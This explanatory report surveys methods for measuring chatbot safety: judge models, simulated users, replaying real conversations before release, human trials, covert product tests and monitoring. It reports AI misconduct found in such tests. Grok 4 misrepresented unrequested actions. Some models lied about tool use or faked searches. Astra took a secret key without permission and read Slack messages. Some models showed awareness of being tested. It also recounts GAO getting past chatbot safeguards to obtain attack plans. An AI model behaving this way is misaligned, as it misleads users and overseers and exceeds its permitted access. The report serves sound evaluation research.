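For four small judge models, the average difference ranged from 1.1% to 7.6%. Changing the structure of the policy's sentences had the largest effect of any one type of rewording, 10.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions to the front had an effect of 9.1% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewording than when asked the same question again. Still, 31% of the changes were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. These changes were probably random, since rewording had no measurable effect overall. A tester could reduce them by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, but this would not correct a consistent bias, such as the tendency to pass harmful Japanese replies.

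The strictness of the policy affected the verdicts far more than its wording did. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the share would be smaller in an ordinary benchmark. But an unsafe-response rate means little unless the publisher states the rule the judge applied.

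### What an imperfect simulator can still find

Testers can find faults without a lifelike user. If a model gives a simulated teenager instructions for self-harm, the reply is as real as one to a person. In a less extreme example, *Petri 2.0* reports that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. xAI, its developer, could investigate this behaviour without knowing how often customers would encounter it.

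This defence works for a stress test if a real person could plausibly bring about the same situation, but not if the harmful reply depends on a mistake by the simulator, such as an invented tool result that contradicts an earlier one. Somebody also has to read the transcript, because an automated search through thousands of conversations will turn up some that the judge wrongly marked as harmful.

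The defence is much weaker when the simulator finds no failures. A simulated user who is always polite, clear and cooperative will not trigger failures that require anger, confusion or an unfamiliar dialect, and running more such conversations will not reveal them. The defence also does not apply to forecasts.

Testers comparing models can repeat the comparison with several simulators to check whether the ranking depends on one of them. This can't rule out faults the simulators share, and most of the 31 simulators made the customer-service agent look better than it was. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

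## Replaying real conversations before release

Simulated users tend to be more polite and forthcoming than real people. A developer with an existing product can instead reuse messages that real users have already sent. In deployment simulation, OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this method predicts a model's behaviour after release.

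In the earlier notation, the test's mix of conditions, *q(x)*, becomes a sample of *p(x)*, the mix that users recently produced. Test designers don't have to choose the wording, language, topics or length of the conversations.

### The five steps

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
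2. The new model writes the next reply, in a copy of the product's usual set-up.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the judge model's instructions. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge scores real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

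The fifth step makes the score a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. The method also has the usual weakness of replayed histories, since the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The judge looked for 20 behaviours, including harassment, sexual content and making up tool results. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

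The simulation was compared with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which covers nine of the 20 behaviours and uses real prompts selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. The second was the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

### Predicting the direction of change

The table shows how often each test correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common, across the nine behaviours and three changes of model.

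| Actual change in the rate | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the larger changes, which matter most to a developer deciding on a release. The challenging prompts were wrong in six cases, three of which concerned extremism. No model had ever failed the extremism prompts, so they gave a tie each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap.

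Before release, a developer also cannot know which rates will change by 1.5-fold, only which ones the simulation predicts will. According to the published figures, the simulation predicted 12 such changes and got the direction right in 10. Both misses were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted large falls in violent content and in help with violent crime, but violent content hardly changed and help with violent crime rose. A prediction of a large change therefore seems to deserve attention, though 12 cases are few.

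### Predicting the rates for GPT-5.4

The forecasts of actual rates were less consistent. These are seven of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
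| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 was nearly exact. The simulation's worst forecast was that calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, would almost disappear. It tripled instead, so the forecast rate was 21 times too low.

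Before seeing the outcomes, the team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. If the judge flags *K* of *N* real replies, a forecast rate *p* gets the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, so the experiment did not support the hypothesis. The published rates also give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both methods.

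This overall comparison depends heavily on a few common behaviours. If fabricated facts were left out, the simulation would do better on average than an assumption of no change. The simulation was also closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, but a developer can never use it to detect that a new model is worse.

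Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any method that gets the rough order of these behaviours right will have a high correlation, because some are about a hundred times as common as others.

The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts is also a reason for some caution. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes them as preregistered. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release, and replaced it on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The change was meant to make the simulation more realistic, but it did not improve every forecast. For harassment, the revised forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 was further from the actual rate of 63.4 than the 46.6 implied by OpenAI's *GPT-5.4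 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two more errors. One was a typo that had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was, and the other had weakened the challenging prompts. With the corrections, the simulation still predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 behaviours (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation.

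### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs technically from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and *r*(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

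$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the whole error. The first factor on the right is the effect of using the old mix of conversations, and the second is that of the replay environment. The two effects can cancel, so the forecast will be right by luck if the old conversations halve a rate and the environment doubles it.

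Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

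No published test has yet shown whether the repair improves forecasts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases". By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations to it reproduced the real rates with a median error of 1.2-fold. That figure measures only the environment, so a forecast's error may differ. OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because the software had changed too much in between.

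OpenAI now compares one simulation with another, so that a distortion affecting both models equally cancels out. It replayed GPT-5.5's conversations to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and predicted that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. *GPT 5.5*, an outside commentary on that model's system card, found that the model's changes in deceptive behaviour seemed to balance out when compared with the replayed rates for GPT-5.4.

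The judge's mistakes can also cancel out when a forecast is compared with real use, which makes the forecast look better than it is. Suppose that 4 replies in 100,000 are truly harmful, and that the judge catches them all but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will flag about 14 replies per 100,000 both in the replay and in real use. The forecast would match the rate in real use, but more than two-thirds of the flagged replies would be harmless. OpenAI suspected a problem of this kind with GPT-5.5, where removing personal details from conversations may have led the judge to wrongly flag replies for fabricated facts.

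The age of the conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, but found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. They now think using only the latest conversations might work better. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt.

### Rare failures and new ones

Replays can reveal only failures that occur in the sample. By the earlier formula for the chance of at least one unsafe reply, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. For a failure with rate *p*, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/*p* replays, or 30 million in this case. OpenAI says that at the scale of its experiments, the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial tests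 for rare, severe harms.

Williams and colleagues suggest that testers could instead replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correct for this oversampling in the calculation. That would help only with dangers that the old conversations can trigger.

The audit also has to detect unfamiliar failures. The team assumed it would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 replies. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often if it occurs in about one in 35,000 replies, or 20 times on average. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

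There is little evidence for the assumption. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT over this period. In a retrospective run, the audit found it in GPT-5.1's simulated replies. But the behaviour was unusually common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would detect rarer or better-hidden misalignment.

### Whether a model recognises a replay

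The researchers used three methods to check whether GPT-5.2 recognized when it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. They also had judges search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Replays | Ordinary tests |
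|---|---|---|---|
| Called a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

A detector labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, so it could not tell the two apart. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

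The contrast with ordinary tests is harder to interpret, because replayed chats differ from them in subject as well as in realism. The ordinary tests included programming tasks and a mathematics competition, and the detector relied largely on their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A fairer approach would compare programming tests with real programming work, which OpenAI's replays of coding agents partly allow.

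### Rebuilding the tools of a coding agent

An agent's next step may depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

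Imitated tools are only as good as the information behind them, so the second model had four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary fault;
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where commands could really run;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

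The team measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of the four aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. The team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the result might not carry over to a different judge.

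A later replay was somewhat less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a figure of 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol picking the real run. The record of the original run also helps less when a new model takes a different path, which may well be how a new kind of misbehaviour begins.

In that replay of 54,218 internal tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, against 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the flagged runs, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor did flag Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

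Astra wrote about tests more often in these replays than in the chats, so the replays may have been easier to recognise as tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so Astra might also suspect tests more often than those models do in real work. Among tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not account for its better result.

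Mishaps such as faulty tools and unexpectedly edited files can also trigger suspicion, even though both occur in real use, according to a reply to a reader's question under the forum announcement *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Replaying public conversations

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so outside testers need a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

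In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. The match is surprisingly good for conversations of that age, especially since about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

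Some predictions were far worse than the averages suggest. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which covered two more models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat may give an outsider a rough picture of ordinary chat, but it is a poor basis for forecasting what agents do.

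Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for one behaviour (presenting uncertain information as certain).

Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented scenarios. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as overconfidence. Sheahan and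 Carroll do not know which. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models. They checked the results with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the check does not rule this out.

### Conversations that the replays leave out

OpenAI's main study replayed only part of ChatGPT's traffic. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise customers or from people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products on the same models.

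People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they least want on record. Suppose that the excluded conversations make up 20% of the total and go wrong three times as often as the rest. The overall rate would then be

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$$

times the forecast. The check after release would not reveal this, because it leaves out the same conversations. Some exclusions protect privacy, and a developer could not simply drop them to get a better forecast.

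Users may also change their habits when a better model arrives. The study measured part of this effect by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, which shifted the estimates by at most about 2.5-fold. But those conversations took place within three weeks of release, and the two models offered much the same features. If a new model can make payments for the first time, no old conversation will contain a request to pay someone. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about releases that add capabilities like this.

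The remaining weakness is that OpenAI's researchers chose the behaviours, ran the judge, made the forecasts and measured the outcomes, all on OpenAI's models. No independent replication seems to have appeared since June 2026. Outsiders can repeat the first four steps with WildChat, but the fifth needs the real rates, which only the developer can measure. An auditor with supervised access to the logs could run that step, using judge instructions fixed in advance and publishing only the totals.

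## Tests with people and on live products

A replayed conversation shows how a new model would answer a real message, but the person who wrote the message never reads the answer, so testers can't learn whether that person would have followed bad advice, misunderstood good advice or asked again. Testers need human participants to study those reactions. They also need to test the finished product, with its filters and account checks switched on, to see how it behaves.

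| Design | What it observes | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | The worst behaviour that skilled people can provoke | Specialists' time | How often ordinary users meet that behaviour |
| Randomised study of ordinary users | What people achieve with a model, compared with people who lack it | Recruitment, pay, ethics review and months of delay | Rare harms, and anything about newer models |
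| Covert test of a public product | The product as customers receive it | Writing and grading cases by hand, so there are few | Why the product failed, and which version failed |
| Monitoring after release | Actual use | Users' privacy, and harm that has already happened | What people do after they close the chat |

### Medical decisions

The largest randomised study of how the public uses language models for medical decisions, led by Andrew Bean, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford summarises it in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The study's 1,298 participants reflected the UK's adult population, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed. Each participant used either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any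 other method they liked, usually a search engine. They then named the likely condition and chose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. People using the same models identified it in less than 35% of cases. Those who used search engines did better, at over 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller for choosing the right action, at about 56% versus 44%.

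Several things have to go right before a person benefits from what a model knows. Suppose that 70% of people describe their symptoms well enough, that the model then names the condition 95% of the time, and that half of the people who see the right answer accept it. These figures are invented, but they give a result close to the real one:

$$0.70 \times 0.95 \times 0.50 \approx 33\%$$

A perfect model would raise the total to only 35%. A benchmark of medical knowledge measures the middle factor, which has the least room to improve.

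The study found problems at each of these points. Participants often didn't know what to mention and struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly having "the worst headache ever", and the model advised urgent care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room.

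Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, and concluded that neither these nor medical benchmarks predicted the failures they saw with real people. This fits the comparisons on tau-bench, where simulated customers gave all the details at once. Adam Mahdi, senior author on the Bean study, told Science News that real people tend to give information slowly.

The participants were healthy people working from a written case. A patient with a real headache can answer questions that the written case doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or confused. The models date from late 2024, so the 35% figure is a poor estimate for current products. The finding that a model can score well and still help users little is more likely to remain true, because much of the difficulty lay in what people typed and what they believed.

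### Novices and biology

The same difficulty could protect the public from a user with dangerous aims. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks of practical work. Their five tasks modelled the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their developers' safety filters.

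Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Leading models had outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers afterwards added a pooled analysis, which estimated an average benefit of 1.4-fold. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a good deal or hindered slightly.

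The trial was too small to settle this. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For a conventional two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

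people. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 317 per group. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the trial as it ran used about 22,600 hours of their time, and the larger one would use about 94,000. For a harm that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, each group would need about 23,500 people. Randomised studies are practical for common outcomes, and rare disasters are far beyond them.

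Novices gained much more from models when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used short-answer questions and coding problems. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio. On many of the tests, novices with a model did about as well as the model alone, or better.

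People used most of the information a model could provide when answering written questions, but little of it when describing symptoms. In the laboratory, part of the problem was probably that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Whether benchmarks overstate or understate risk

Benchmark scores can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether harm comes from the model failing to help its user or succeeding. A 95% benchmark score makes a medical chatbot look safer than it is, because patients are harmed when they don't get useful knowledge from it. With weapons, the user has to get the knowledge from the model for it to cause harm, so an expert-level score on a biology benchmark can make the model look more dangerous than it is in a novice's hands.

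At identifying conditions, chatbot users scored a little over five points lower than people using search engines and about 60 points lower than the model on its own. A health service deciding whether to warn people against chatbots needs the first figure, since most people would otherwise search the web. The second is useful to a developer because it shows how much a better interface might improve users' scores.

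The laboratory trial could understate the danger. Some participants used the models very little, and 40% of those given access to models never uploaded an image. A determined person might practise for longer than eight weeks, and newer models may give better help. But the organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

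### Expert testers and the ARIA pilot

Experts find failures much faster than trials do. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them, or nearly two per person per day, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Political pressure reportedly kept the results from being published, so nobody outside the exercise can use them to fix a product.

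The exercise was part of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme of the US standards agency NIST that combines three kinds of test. Model testing sends fixed prompts to an application, red teaming has people try to break its rules, and field testing has people use it for an ordinary purpose. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without spoilers.

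Annotators read 508 conversations from the pilot. NIST (2025) published example results for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. These are the scores from the annotators' labels:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

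NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but each row can be read on its own. The fixed prompts gave the lowest risk for two applications and by far the highest for the third, so no single correction would convert fixed-prompt scores into field results. The choice of prompts may explain the meal planner's score. They included requests for vegetarian hamburgers and hot dogs and for meat "the more raw, the better", which are awkward for a meal planner to handle. There were only eight of them, and just three for the television guide, so one odd reply could change a score substantially.

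For one application, the television guide, field testing produced the highest risk score of the three kinds of test only when NIST averaged the annotators' scores with questionnaires from the testers. Field testing then scored 4.29, against 3.55 for red teaming. The guide's ordinary users were less satisfied than the annotators' labels alone would suggest.

NIST used television spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information so that members of the public could attack a safeguard without any risk of learning something harmful. This choice weakens construct validity, because an application that reveals the end of a series might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The field testers also followed instructions, such as to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal, so NIST calls the conditions "pseudo-real world". The pilot is better evidence that the three tests can disagree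 than of how often they disagree.

### Covert tests of public products

A developer that knows a test is under way can prepare for it, and a test of the model alone leaves out the product's filters. Covert testers avoid both problems by using the product through ordinary customer accounts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN published such a test in March 2026. They had posed as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots, as Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes. Each of 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, used four scripted messages. The first two hinted at violent intentions, and the last two asked about locations and weapons. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the testers tried each combination twice, which gives

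$$10 \times 18 \times 2 \times 2 = 720 \text{ scored replies}$$

or 72 per chatbot. A reply counted as assistance if it contained usable information about weapons or targets, according to MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026), a repost of a news article. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. Perplexity did so in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Claude refused in 68% and Snapchat's My AI in 54%.

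If the 72 replies were independent, the 95% interval around Claude's 68% would be

$$0.68 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{72}}$$

or about 57% to 79%. They were not independent, because each scenario supplied four of them. If all four always agreed, the sample would amount to 18 cases and the interval would run from about 46% to 90%. That is wide enough to leave the order of Claude and My AI in doubt, but Perplexity and Claude clearly behaved differently on these scripts.

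The test can't measure how often chatbots help real teenagers plan attacks, because the researchers wrote warning signs into the scenarios and very few teenagers send such messages. Some "assisted" replies also give an attacker little, since anyone can find a map of a school. The test is mainly evidence about whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user said two messages earlier. Claude evidently could, since one of its refusals cited the pattern of the user's questions, from revenge on bullies to a school map to knives. Repeating the last two messages after a harmless opening would show whether a chatbot refuses because of the warning signs or because the questions are about weapons.

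The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used far fewer cases and put more effort into each. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), it picked the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to a scenario involving either an explosive device or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO ran the tests in spring 2026 and released the results in November.

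GAO reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that all four platforms it tested produced feasible plans in under 12 hours each. Safeguards triggered every time, but GAO got past them with common techniques. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which a judge model cannot do. The information was not new, but GAO found that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

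Four successes in four attempts are enough to reject the claim that these safeguards stop a persistent user, but too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the probability of four out of four (*p*⁴) would be below 5% only if *p* was below about 47%. That figure also applies only to GAO's investigators, who may be more skilled or more patient than most attackers. The tests can't rank the platforms, because two faced one scenario and two the other, and GAO labelled the results A to D without naming the products.

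Researchers should also test the saving of weeks or months directly, by having a second team plan the same attack with a search engine. In the biology trial, that kind of comparison found only a small and uncertain benefit, despite an impressive benchmark result.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers people's actual conversations, at a scale no trial can match. OpenAI checked its forecasts against the real rates that monitoring supplied. NIST hopes that field tests will reveal how often, and for whom, an interaction does good or harm. A developer could in principle use its logs to measure how often this happens across a whole product, but logs rarely show what people did next, such as whether anyone followed bad medical advice.

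Detection alone also does not prevent harm. *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (Better Internet for Kids, 2026) records CCDH's account of a case in which OpenAI staff flagged a user's conversations internally but did not tell the police, and the user later allegedly killed eight people.

Deciding whether to report a user is hard because violent users are rare. Suppose that 100 of a product's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a monitor catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flagged user in 1,000 would be dangerous. Reviewers would have to read private conversations to find the dangerous users, and reporting everyone flagged would send the police after many innocent people, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

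GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that developers told the agency models could still be open to attack or produce false and biased output despite continuous monitoring. Monitoring also covers only the developer's own servers, so the developer can't see conversations people have with a model they run themselves from downloaded weights.

### Consent and changing models

The people a chatbot could harm most are the hardest for researchers to test. No ethics board would let a researcher assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of encouraging self-harm. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as healthy adults given a written description of an illness, investigators posing as 13-year-olds, or a laboratory exercise that only models the dangerous work. Each substitute loses some of the realism that was the reason for involving people.

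Getting permission for tests with people also takes effort. Before the biology trial began, an ethics board approved its protocol and every participant gave written consent. The organisers paid people by the hour and let them leave without penalty, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. An advisory board then had to weigh the risks of publishing the results. A company that watches its own users or tries a new model on some of them may need much less permission, although those users never volunteered for an experiment.

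The models also change while studies are being run and published. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the biology trial ended, and participants could switch to it, so the trial measured a changing mixture of models. The trial's results appeared six months later. The models in the Oxford study were over a year old by the time *Nature Medicine* published it. Google and OpenAI responded to the CCDH test by saying they had already released newer models, while Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes.

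A newer model isn't necessarily safer, and scripts make this easy to check. CCDH asked ChatGPT a list of questions about self-harm and similar subjects through accounts for 13-year-olds, and 43% of the replies contained harmful content. When it asked the same questions after the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had described as safer, 53% did. Repeating the Oxford study on a new model, however, would mean recruiting hundreds of people again. Using one version of a model for the whole study could make the results easier to reproduce, but customers would probably be using another version by the time the study ended.

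## Combining many cheap tests with a few realistic ones

Tests with people are expensive, so a tester may have thousands of benchmark results but only a few hundred from realistic conversations. The benchmark results give a precise average that may be biased. Realistic conversations reduce that bias, but a few hundred of them leave a wide margin of error. A tester who runs some of the same cases both ways can combine the two sets of results, and the combined estimate is sometimes more precise than the estimate from spending the whole budget on realistic tests.

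### Correcting a cheap average

Survey statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. It has four steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of cases from the mix of use that the forecast is about.
2. Run the cheap test on all of them, for example by sending one message and having a judge model score the reply.
3. Run the realistic test on a random few of the same cases, for example by paying people to hold the conversation and experts to rate it.
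4. Use the cases with both results to correct the cheap average.

The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{\text{few}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{all}} - \bar{x}_{\text{few}}\big)$$

Here *y* stands for failures in the realistic test, *x* for failures in the cheap one, and λ is a weight that should be larger the more closely the two tests agree.

Suppose a model fails the cheap test in 10% of 20,000 cases, and 400 of those cases also go through the realistic test. Among the 400, the model fails the cheap test 46 times (11.5%) and the realistic one 45 times (11.25%). The 400 seem to include slightly too many hard cases, because the cheap failure rate is higher among them than among all 20,000. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate comes down to

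$$11.25 + 0.8 \times (10 - 11.5) = 10.05\%$$

The cheap test can be badly biased without biasing the estimate. If the test missed half of all failures, both of its averages would fall by half, and the expected difference between them would still be zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives nearly the same formula and confirms that it is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the cheap measure is biased.

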